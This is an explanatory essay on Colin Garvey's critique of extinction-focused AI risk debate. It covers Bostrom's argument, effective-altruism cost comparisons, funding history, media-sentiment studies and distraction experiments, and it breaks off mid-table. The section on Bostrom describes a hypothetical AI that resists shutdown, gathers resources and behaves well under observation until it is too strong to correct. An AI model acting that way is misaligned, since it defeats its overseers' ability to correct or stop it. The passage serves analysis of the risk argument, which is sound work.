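# Colin Garvey's critique of expert-led thinking about AI existential risk

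## Who is Colin Garvey, and which account of AI risk does Garvey criticise?

Colin Garvey, who has published as Shunryu Colin Garvey since about 2020, is an American scholar of science and technology studies (STS), a social science that studies how people make, use and govern science and technology. Between 2017 and 2021, Garvey argued that experts and journalists had narrowed the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence too early, and to the wrong question, by asking whether a machine cleverer than any human might wipe out humanity. In Garvey's view, a small elite was deciding what AI to build, and most of the people who would live with the results had no say.

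Garvey thinks too much attention goes to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In most accounts, this risk comes from superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. People who worry about it mostly work on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

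### Career and writings

Garvey was born in Indiana in 1984 and studied Japanese at Vassar College. In 2008 he went to Japan to teach English in schools in Niigata Prefecture, where he took up Zen meditation and became the disciple of a local priest, according to The Mainichi's profile *American Buddhist priest, sociologist working for regional revitalization in Japan*. He then entered the doctoral programme in science and technology studies (STS) at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. According to an interview from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *HAI Fellow Colin Garvey* (2020), he returned to America in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's public warning about AI soon afterwards prompted his research. The Mainichi gives 2012 as the date of his return, which fits better with four years of teaching and seven of doctoral work.

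Garvey's adviser was Edward (Ned) Woodhouse, who had studied how societies avoided catastrophe with nuclear power, genetic engineering and other risky technologies. Garvey applied Woodhouse's framework, Intelligent Trial and Error, to AI.

The first publications were two short student abstracts for conferences held in early 2018. *AI Risk Mitigation through Democratic Governance* (Garvey, 2017) outlined his dissertation on the risks of AI, which he sorted into seven dimensions, and what anyone can do about them. The other abstract, *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed the remedy, democratizing AI. Several large technology companies had announced that they would "democratize" AI. Garvey thought their plans looked much like earlier schemes for free software and open access, and he wanted the word to have its political meaning.

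*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), published in March 2018, is a history of American AI from 1956 to 1996 that traces how researchers' promises, and later their warnings about Japan, affected their funders' budgets. In 2019, Garvey published two papers in the journal *OMICS*, one with Chandler Maskal, on news coverage of AI and what Garvey calls Terminator Syndrome, the belief that negative, film-inspired reporting causes public worry about AI. Garvey's thesis, *Averting a.i. catastrophe* (Garvey, 2019), followed in August. In its abstract, Garvey traces every kind of AI risk to technocratic decision making, in which decisions are reserved to technical experts and executives. Garvey also published an article that year on the Fifth Generation, Japan's state computing project of the 1980s.

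Garvey then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford, split between the AI institute and a centre for international security. The 2020 interview, from this period, is the plainest statement of Garvey's views. The last two items are historical. In *New Article on History of AI Criticism*, a message to a mailing list for historians of computing, Garvey (2021) announced an article on Mortimer Taube, an information scientist who attacked the idea of thinking machines in 1961. The message also listed "Artificial Intelligence & its Discontents", a special journal issue that Garvey had edited.

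Garvey also planned a book based on the thesis, *Terminated? How Societies Can Avert the Coming AI Catastrophe*. The manuscript was under review in the winter of 2020–21, according to Stanford HAI's profile *Shunryu Colin Garvey*. By then Garvey had moved back to Japan to finish training for the Zen priesthood, and he planned to join a start-up afterwards as head of AI strategy. *Shunryu Garvey*, an undated entry on Zotero, a site for researchers, places him at a Zen temple in Niigata, working on a book about governing AI. As far as the public record shows, no such book has come out, and Garvey has written nothing on AI risk since 2021.

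Garvey's critique is a small body of work, much of it in outline, and all of it predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Garvey has not responded in print to any of the arguments about extinction made since then.

### The argument from superintelligence

Garvey criticises the account of AI risk that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put into its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom first argues that machines could become more intelligent than humans. Evolution produced the human brain without foresight and under tight limits of size and energy, and there is no reason to think that greater intelligence is impossible. Engineers might achieve it by writing software, copying a brain into a computer, or taking some other route.

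They might also pass it quickly. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers supply all the effort. Once the machine is good at AI research, it supplies some of the effort, and each improvement increases its share. Unless improvements become harder as fast as the effort grows, progress accelerates, perhaps enough to put one system far ahead of everything else in the world.

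A system like that need not share human goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, which does not determine what those goals are. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand human morality perfectly well and have no motive to follow it.

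In this argument, a machine indifferent to people can be dangerous without malice, because some intermediate goals help with any final goal. These are staying in operation, keeping the final goal unaltered, becoming more capable, and gaining resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A machine cannot make paperclips or prove theorems once it is switched off, so a system with either aim has a reason to prevent this. People can reach the switch, and they occupy land and use energy that the system could put to other purposes.

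Bostrom concludes that the makers must solve the problem of control before they build the system. He argues that they can't rely on testing, because a system with the wrong goals would do best to behave well under observation while it was still weak. By the time it showed its aims, it would be too strong to correct. Bostrom and Garvey differ most in method here, because Garvey's framework of trial and error needs errors that people can survive and learn from, while Bostrom argues that the decisive error would leave nobody able to learn from it.

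The argument has limits that its defenders mostly accept. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones training will produce. Instrumental convergence applies to systems that pursue goals consistently over long periods, which a given AI system may or may not do. Bostrom shows that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee safety, but this leaves open how probable the disaster is.

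### From a danger to a priority

Even a sound argument for a danger leaves open whether a donor or a government should work on it ahead of malaria. The best-known answer comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, where money and work do the most good, and a major funder of AI safety. Effective altruists compare problems by scale (how much good a full solution would do), neglectedness (how little others already spend) and tractability (how far extra effort moves the problem). One common version multiplies them:

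*good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)*

The three terms stand for scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose, to use invented figures, that AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century, that the world spends 100 million dollars a year on preventing this, and that doubling the budget for one year would remove a hundredth of the risk. The extra 100 million dollars would then lower the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is 800,000 lives saved in expectation, at 125 dollars each. If a good malaria charity saves a life for 5,000 dollars, the same money would save 20,000 people there. The guess about the risk reduction would have to be forty times too high for the two to save the same number of lives.

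That calculation counts only people now alive. Many effective altruists also count future generations, which makes the totals far larger. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom cautiously estimated that extinction would prevent ten thousand trillion (10^16) future lives. By that estimate, lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

The argument is weak because it depends on how much a given sum of money reduces the risk, which nobody can measure without a record of past extinctions to count. If the true reduction in the example were one in 10 million, the cost would be 125,000 dollars a life, and spending on malaria would save far more lives for the same money. Counting future people makes the case look safer than it is, since a large enough number of them will outweigh almost any doubt about the estimate. Effective altruists disagree about whether to trust reasoning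 that rests on tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

### A restatement from 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case again in 2025, with much less hedging than Bostrom, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are principals of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. Huntington (2026), reviewing the book in a medical journal, explains that it is about the phase after current AI, when AI systems take over developing more advanced ones. A review in *India's World* identifies the same mechanism as Bostrom, in which an intelligent system seeks resources and narrow safety measures fail against a creative adversary.

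Yudkowsky and Soares propose a different remedy, though. They want an international treaty to halt AI development, with inspectors monitoring clusters of AI chips as they now monitor nuclear facilities. They also distrust the industry. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics-teaching programme at the University of Texas, they think researchers are in denial about how hard alignment is, and they quote Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Their views on both the remedy and the industry are closer to Garvey's than those of the writers he was writing about in 2017, but they still start from extinction and have already decided what the public should want.

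### Why 2014?

According to Garvey, extinction came to dominate the debate about AI risk after Hawking raised the alarm in a series of newspaper articles in 2014 and others quickly joined in. The field of AI had historically paid little attention to risk. In Garvey's view, these early, prominent warnings set the terms for later debate and left little room for subtler positions, even as press attention grew.

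The best-known article appeared in *The Independent* in May 2014 (the Stanford HAI interview places it in *The Guardian*). Hawking wrote it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They warned that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, unless people learned how to avoid the risks. Bostrom's book came out that summer. By the end of the year, Elon Musk had compared work on AI to summoning a demon, and Hawking had told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

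2014 is a sound date for when newspapers and the public took notice. The idea is much older. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Yudkowsky co-founded the forerunner of MIRI in 2000. The claim of a lock-in has weaker support. Garvey cites a magazine article about Musk and doesn't measure which other views lost ground. His own later remarks also suggest that Hawking started only the present round of an old argument. In the 2020 interview, Garvey recalls wide public deliberation about automation in the 1950s and 1960s and about AI in the 1980s, including panels on social impact at a leading computing conference in 1984, all of which was forgotten whenever enthusiasm for AI collapsed.

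### Who exactly is the target?

In the 2017 abstract, Garvey divides the debate into utopians, who see no risk, and dystopians, who see only existential risk. As examples of the dystopian view, he cites Bostrom's book and *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 collection edited by the philosopher Vincent Müller, and he adds Russell in later writing. Garvey objects that the two camps leave no room for steering, because "either nothing needs to be done, or nothing can be done."

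The second half of that sentence is unfair to the people cited. Bostrom spends a good part of *Superintelligence* on ways to control such a system. Garvey also treats existential risk as extinction alone, while Bostrom's definition includes futures where people survive but lose their prospects for good, for example under a lasting tyranny. Garvey's narrower charge in the same abstract holds up better. He writes that the safety strategies he encountered in his fieldwork, which included AI conferences, concentrated on technical questions and largely ignored the economic, social and political setting in which people decide to build risky systems.

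By 2020 Garvey's emphasis had moved to inevitability. He told Stanford HAI that both utopian and dystopian stories encourage technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path to which society can only adapt. He thinks people use this belief politically, in ways that benefit those who profit from AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) supports part of this. It analysed manifesto-style documents and found deterministic framing in both MIRI's case for existential risk and the investor Marc Andreessen's case for faster development. But it found the same framing in a text from the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group critical of the industry, so determinism is not unique to those who fear extinction.

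Garvey does not mention effective altruism in the 2017 abstract, the thesis abstract, the 2018 history or the 2020 interview. Any disagreement between Garvey and effective altruists must therefore be inferred from their positions, though the inference is fairly easy. The expected-value sum adds up lives without regard to whose they are or who put them in danger, while Garvey wants to know "the who as much as the what", meaning which people create the risks of AI and which people bear them.

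## What does Garvey say the focus on extinction leaves out?

Garvey never set out the argument in numbered steps, but the abstracts, the thesis summary and the 2020 interview fit together roughly like this:

1. The debate about AI offers two positions. Utopians see no risk, so nobody needs to act. Dystopians see only extinction, so nobody can do anything.
2. Both stories make AI's path look inevitable. People who believe this ask how to adapt to AI, when they could be choosing what kind of AI they want. This suits those who profit and leaves those at risk with few options.
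3. The people who do work on safety mostly treat it as a technical matter and ignore who decides what to build.
4. Risks of every kind come from leaving those decisions to technical experts and executives.
5. A minority stands to gain from AI, while a majority bears the danger.
6. So reducing the risks requires a change in who decides.

Some of these claims are about how people talk about AI, and others are about how companies and armies build it. One kind could be wrong while the other is right. For example, even if Bostrom is not a fatalist, Garvey could still be right that executives are imposing risks on everyone else.

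### The AI risk horizon

In the thesis, Garvey calls his map of these dangers the "AI risk horizon". Its seven dimensions are military, political, economic, social, environmental, psycho-physiological and existential. In the 2017 abstract, Garvey describes four of them and only names the other three.

In his military examples, Garvey worried about autonomous weapons rather than the Terminator. The United States, China and Russia were leading their development. Supporters argued that these weapons would save lives, but Garvey expected them to bring many new problems, though he didn't say which.

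Garvey's political examples come from the 2016 American presidential election. He wrote that Facebook's news feed and Google's search results had shut voters into echo chambers, that right-wing groups had used AI to spread fake news, and that new modelling techniques had let campaigns target the people easiest to manipulate. Later research on echo chambers was less alarming. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in how polarised they were. AI may still give elites better tools for manipulating opinion, but the 2016 election is weaker evidence for this than it seemed at the time.

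Garvey quoted two estimates of how many jobs were at risk of automation. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the figure at 47 per cent of the American workforce. In a 2016 paper, it was 9 per cent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Neither figure was a forecast of how many jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, while the later researchers looked at the tasks within individual jobs and found that most jobs included some that were hard to automate. Garvey took the gap between the estimates as a sign of how uncertain the experts were.

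*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes a similar fear in the early 1960s, when a government bibliography listed over 800 publications on automation and its effects. The fear faded once AI researchers failed to deliver the thinking machines they had promised. Today's machines can do much of what those researchers promised, so the earlier false alarm is a poor guide to the present.

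Garvey counts discrimination among the social risks, since AI that learns from human data reproduces human biases. One of his examples is ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The software's maker replied that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be fair by both measures. Garvey doesn't discuss this dispute, but it supports his argument. Better engineering could not have settled it, because somebody had to choose which kind of error the courts would accept, and the defendants had no part in that choice.

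Garvey says much less about the environment. On psychological harm, he told Stanford HAI that deaths of despair and rising teenage depression and suicide were early evidence of a "profound kind of spiritual suffering". He argued that material abundance had not given people a sense of meaning. He did not blame AI for these problems, but he feared it could make them worse.

The 2017 abstract listed this worry as the seventh dimension, "spiritual", and did not list existential risk. In the 2019 thesis, "existential" replaced "spiritual" as the seventh dimension. So Garvey doesn't deny that AI could cause human extinction, but he treats it as one of several risks with the same origin.

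### Who gains and who pays

Garvey summarises his claim about distribution in the thesis abstract, where he writes that "one person's risk is another's profit". He later told Stanford HAI that the major problems of this century are about distribution, because there is already enough to go around but a small fraction of humanity monopolises it.

National income in America has shifted the same way, with a smaller share going to workers and a larger share to owners. But workers' share had been falling for decades before the present AI boom, so the decline is not good evidence about AI's effects. Garvey's claim also mostly leaves out the benefits to ordinary users, who choose to use many AI tools.

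Extinction fits the claim awkwardly, since it would kill the elite along with everyone else. The gains would still be unequal, though, and this affects how much risk a person would accept. Suppose someone expects a benefit *B* if AI goes well and a loss *L* if it kills them. The gamble is worth taking, for that person, as long as the chance of disaster is below

*B ÷ (B + L)*

If extinction counts as a loss of 100, an owner who expects to gain 50 would accept a risk of up to 33 per cent, while a worker who expects to gain 1 would accept about 1 per cent. Garvey doesn't make this calculation, but it is the most natural way to extend his claim to extinction. It implies that the people who decide could sensibly take a risk that most others would refuse.

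Garvey's claim that every risk comes from technocratic decision making is harder to accept. His best example is privacy. When a company trains a model on people's data without their consent, he says, calling this an ethical problem doesn't tell anyone how to solve it. He prefers to say that the company made the decision with nobody present to defend the public's right to privacy, which at least suggests a remedy.

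Other risks grow when more people have access to AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that language models could give small groups, or even individuals, the expert knowledge to make biological weapons. Public control would not solve alignment either, because a parliament that voted to build a superintelligence would face the same technical problem as a company. Garvey can fairly claim that a few people currently decide whether to take these risks, and how fast.

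### Fatalism and inevitability

The charge of fatalism is unfair to Bostrom, and even more unfair to many of today's campaigners. Keep The Future Human, a campaign essay, proposes that society close the "Gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can. Developers would still build narrow systems and passive question-answering "oracles". Society would thus be choosing what kind of AI to have, which Garvey said the dystopian story prevented.

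Garvey's argument about inevitability is better supported. In *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, he counted the assumption that AI is inevitable as a barrier to public debate because it leaves people only two positions, for or against. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, see signs of the same assumption in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century and acknowledges that slowing or halting its development could help, yet he recommends research into aligned AGI over delay or democratic control. Cremer and Kemp suggest that Ord either assumes the technology is coming anyway or wants it for what it could bring, though only the first explanation would be determinism.

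Garvey offers no evidence in the interview that people deliberately use the idea of inevitability for political ends. But his argument depends only on the idea's effect, which is that people who think they have no choice will not ask for one.

### What safety researchers study

Garvey based his complaint that safety researchers ignore politics on his own fieldwork. A review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offers a more systematic check. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and papers that did not fit, they kept 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the three researchers. They found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

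That is good support for Garvey on journal articles but weaker support on the whole field, since much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and reports, as Bareis and colleagues point out. Their search would also miss work on AI and politics that never mentions catastrophe.

Safety research has broadened since Garvey wrote, too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six dangers:

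- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- sudden loss of control
- gradual loss of control
- environmental risk
- geopolitical risk

Anderson, Bengio and colleagues (2026) identify seven ways AI could damage democratic and social institutions, and present this as a complement to work on loss of control. Stuart Russell, one of the co-authors, also signed the 2014 article with Hawking. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, discusses concentrated power in the interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*.

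Garvey's description of safety work as narrowly technical is therefore out of date, although critics of that work were right that something was missing. The field has changed mainly in that experts now study more topics. Garvey also wanted to change who takes part, and studying more topics doesn't do that.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Garvey's claim that Hawking's warnings stifled other views is an early form of what people now call the distraction argument. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also worried that stories about superintelligence, though important, might draw attention away from pressing issues. These were opinions, but researchers can test whether such stories have this effect on the public.

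In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or benefits. A control group read none. All then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how much each would matter.

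The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The adjusted *p*-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
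| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction without making them consistently less worried about anything else. The only result that supports the distraction claim is that participants in the second experiment rated the impact of present harms lower, and this did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones throughout.

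This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry. It is much weaker evidence against Garvey, who was writing about a public debate over several years, not the effect of five headlines. Parliamentary committees have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so one subject can displace another in their work even if it doesn't in people's minds. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

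Nobody has shown such displacement either. Swoboda and colleagues examine the separate claims within the distraction argument, including that talk of extinction increases investment in AI and lets executives dominate policy, and find the causal links unsupported. For instance, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to 25.2 billion dollars, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. (One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) On the other side, Bareis and colleagues point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023. This shows that the warning had influence, but to show distraction, someone would have to identify what politicians dropped to make room for it.

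The figures on money have the same gap. In the first version of their chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2021) calculated that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had given 196 million dollars for work on risks from AI, not all of them existential, and 99 million for biosecurity and pandemics. The foundation clearly cared a lot about AI, but without the argument about extinction it might have spent the money on malaria rather than on algorithmic bias.

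### Does extinction outweigh the rest?

Garvey doesn't weight his seven dimensions of risk, which people who put extinction first consider the main defect. A court can stop using biased software and a government can support people who lose their jobs, but nobody can reverse extinction. If the probability of extinction is more than tiny, listing it beside six other risks without weights could badly mislead anyone with a limited budget.

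This objection is right about the list, but it doesn't justify studying extinction alone, because the risks are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present social and political harms may make other existential risks worse. A country that can't agree on basic facts, for example, will find it harder to agree on a treaty. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the links between them. Garvey could agree without changing his argument.

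Cremer and Kemp question how the field measures scale. Both study existential risk and think research on human extinction is overdue. They criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that the best future needs maximal technology and may belong to beings who have replaced humans, that more happy lives are always better, and that the far future matters most. Some estimates in this tradition run to 10^58 simulated lives.

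These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. On Bostrom's early definition, as Cremer and Kemp read it, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had killed everyone. They doubt that most people would agree. In one of the few surveys of philosophers' moral views, only 23.6 per cent were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and fewer still would hold the specific theory behind these calculations. Cremer and Kemp also warn that trying to prevent catastrophes could itself be dangerous. Bostrom has argued that prevention may sometimes require extreme surveillance, which an authoritarian government could take over.

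None of this refutes the simpler case for preventing extinction, which is that extinction would kill everyone now alive. Cremer and Kemp accept that people with very different values can agree on that. They object to a small, unrepresentative group deciding which other futures are worth protecting and which risks are worth taking to reach them.

Garvey had made a similar complaint about elites and inevitability before the first version of Cremer and Kemp's chapter appeared in 2021. Cremer and Kemp are mostly concerned with the scholars who define existential risk and advise governments about it. Garvey's main addition is to start with the people who fund, build and sell AI, and ask what they stand to gain. He also says much more about harms well short of catastrophe. He criticises the priority given to extinction, but only Cremer and Kemp examine the moral assumptions behind it.

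## Why does Garvey doubt that experts should define the risks?

In the abstract of the 2019 thesis, Garvey warns against letting technical experts define AI's risks. People who adopt the experts' categories may also adopt their hype and their habit of looking for danger in the technology while overlooking the people who build, own and use it. Garvey gives reasons for this warning in other writings, which cover how AI researchers raised money, what happened to their early critics, and how the researchers explained public worry about their work.

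### Promises that raised money

Garvey's history of American AI begins with the idea from linguistics that a promise commits the speaker to a future course of action. A researcher can therefore receive money for a promise years before anyone learns whether it will be kept.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, made the best-known promises. They told a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America, which had close ties to the military, that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music. When they published these predictions in 1958, the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that they were "magnificent" but not scientific writing. Simon and Newell answered that responsible scientists ought to alert the country's leaders to developments only a decade away. The Defense Department was then setting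 up its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Over the next decade, the agency funded work by Simon, Newell and other AI pioneers on an unprecedented scale.

The thinking machines did not arrive, and ARPA cut its contracts in the early 1970s. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that researchers felt they could not promise less in a new proposal than in the previous one, so they promised more.

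### The threat from Japan

Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, revived the field in the 1980s with "expert systems", programs that apply rules gathered from specialists such as doctors and chemists. According to Garvey, he also found a new way to raise money. Japan's government had consulted him while planning its Fifth Generation project. In an invited speech in Tokyo in 1981, Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the Japanese project.

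In a 1983 book, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of national wealth. Japan had few resources, so it had to dominate the knowledge industry, and they presented the project as its attempt to do so. They called for a large American programme in reply, on grounds of national defence as well as business. Governments soon spent heavily:

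| Programme | Backer | Budget | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan | $500 million | 10 years |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | DARPA | $1 billion | 10 years |
| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion | 5 years |
| Alvey | United Kingdom | $500 million | 5 years |

The three Western programmes together had six times the Japanese budget, and 13 American companies also formed a research consortium. Yet the Fifth Generation was a basic research project with no plans for commercial products. When the boom collapsed at the end of the decade, American computer scientists called the Japanese project a failure. Garvey complains that nobody judged the Western programmes by the same standard.

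The historian Thomas Haigh tells much the same story in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, and calls Feigenbaum's campaign hugely successful. Feigenbaum later said the book had helped to sell the DARPA programme. Haigh adds that politicians also wanted to profit from a widespread belief in a coming information society, so Feigenbaum was not the only cause.

Garvey's argument is weaker for the 1960s and 1970s, where the main evidence that promises brought in funding is that the funding came after them. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh points out that ARPA funded well-connected groups without competitive review or fixed deliverables. The first head of its computing office had taught at MIT, gave it a great deal of money, and later returned to work there. Researchers with such connections may not have needed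 extravagant promises. Congress also helped cause the funding cuts by barring ARPA in 1973 from funding research without a direct military purpose.

Haigh also doubts that AI as a whole shrank in the 1970s. Membership of the main American association for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members then gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Garvey complains that insiders wrote the history of AI, but he relies on them too. He takes his sequence of booms from an AI developer, Yutaka Matsuo, and his account of the first crash largely from the recollections of Moravec and Feigenbaum.

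Some insiders also expected trouble. At the field's main American conference in 1984, the Yale researcher Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster within five years, with DARPA's autonomous vehicles failing to drive and companies losing interest. DARPA abandoned its vehicle in 1987. Companies found that programs meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its programs. McDermott was as much an expert as Feigenbaum, but his forecast gave nobody a reason to spend money on AI.

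### The race with China

In 2018, Garvey thought the pattern was starting again, with China in Japan's place. But he acknowledged that this threat "may have some substance behind it", because the Chinese government had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to share research between its civilian and military sectors.

That caution was wise, because the best Chinese models are now some months behind the strongest public American ones, and Japan never came that close. But people who warn of a real threat can still benefit from the warning. In the 2020 interview with Stanford HAI, Garvey said that big technology companies were persuading officials to spend more on military AI, and that people in security circles justified this by saying America had no choice but to defeat China. He expected a long contest to be a race to the bottom. He also asked why democracy was missing from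 what the American government called "AI with American values", since China now had market values too.

Garvey gives no evidence in the interview that the companies exaggerated the danger. The comparison with Japan shows only that people have used a foreign rival to argue for AI spending before. Officials still have to judge China's abilities from current evidence, and much of that evidence will come from the experts Garvey distrusts.

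### Mortimer Taube and the case for outside critics

Garvey objects to insider histories partly because they leave out critics. In the usual account, the two critics who matter are Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, both philosophers at Berkeley. Garvey has tried to bring attention back to an earlier critic, Mortimer Taube, who directed research divisions at the Library of Congress and built a successful data-processing business. Taube published *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* in 1961.

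Taube read the AI literature closely for hidden assumptions. He thought researchers had made "thinking machines" seem real largely by citing one another. According to Garvey's summary of the 2021 article, Taube criticized the General Problem Solver, an early program by Simon, Newell and a colleague that was supposed to reason about many kinds of problems. He also objected to the doctrine behind such work, that the brain is only a machine and another machine can therefore simulate it.

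Taube concluded that science needed critics like those in literature and music. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explained the reasoning in a review. In most sciences, experiments expose bad work sooner or later. Taube thought AI lacked this check because it dealt with logic and man-made machines rather than with nature. Editors, colleagues and officials who shared the field's assumptions could not provide the check either, since they would correct details without questioning the whole enterprise. The public was paying for expensive computers, so someone outside the field ought to ask whether the work was worth doing. Weinberg acknowledged that such critics will usually know less than the specialists they criticise.

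The premise about experiments is less convincing than it once was. People still disagree about whether a machine thinks, but anyone can check whether it wins at chess or whether its proof is valid. Critics of AI have also made bad predictions. Haigh remarks that the field's boosters were wrong but "their critics were not always right".

Taube's question of whether the work is worth doing holds up better, because no experiment can answer it. A working program shows that researchers can do what they said they could, but not whether the public should pay for it or live with the consequences. Garvey admires Taube for asking this as someone who knew the technology and spoke for the public good. Taube's example is therefore a good argument for independent experts, but a weaker one for ordinary citizens, who lack his training and the independence he had from owning a business.

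### Do newspapers frighten people about AI?

Many AI researchers have blamed newspapers for public worry about AI, which makes the worry easy to ignore. Garvey and Maskal named this belief Terminator Syndrome because it can terminate public discussion before it starts. A researcher who thinks people are worried only because newspapers misled them has no reason to ask what they are worried about. Scholars in Garvey's field call the general attitude the deficit model, which holds that the public objects because it lacks information and that more information will end the objections.

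Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether the coverage was negative. They ran news data from 1956 to 2018 through Google's Cloud Natural Language tool, which scores a text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) and separately measures how much emotion it contains. The scores did not support the claim of a negative bias.

Other studies of the same period support this. In *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, researchers judged 78 of 90 newspaper articles on AI in health to be positive, eight balanced and four negative. Nearly all the articles were British. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a 2018 British study in which nearly 60 per cent of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources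 came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. If anything, the coverage was the opposite of what the experts complained about, because the industry was supplying much of it.

One limit of the method is that the software measures the tone of the words, so a cheerful report on a new autonomous weapon can score as positive. Garvey and Maskal also tested only half of the belief, because they measured what newspapers printed and not what readers felt. A few vivid stories might frighten people even if most coverage is positive. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, five headlines about extinction made participants somewhat more worried about it, which suggests that this can happen.

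The result is also a problem for Garvey's own account of 2014. In the 2017 abstract, Garvey described media coverage as "frenzied" and argued that Hawking's warnings had locked the debate onto extinction. Extinction may have dominated arguments about risk, but if most reporting stayed positive, those arguments were a small part of what newspapers printed about AI.

Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied nearly 70,000 headlines and reported persistent fear-laden language, which they blame for feeding "AI phobia" and resistance to the technology. The preprint, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), has the details. The researchers collected headlines from Google News between November 2020 and February 2024 and kept 67,091 after cleaning. They ran three tools that score the tone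 of words:

| Tool | Range | Average score |
|---|---|---|
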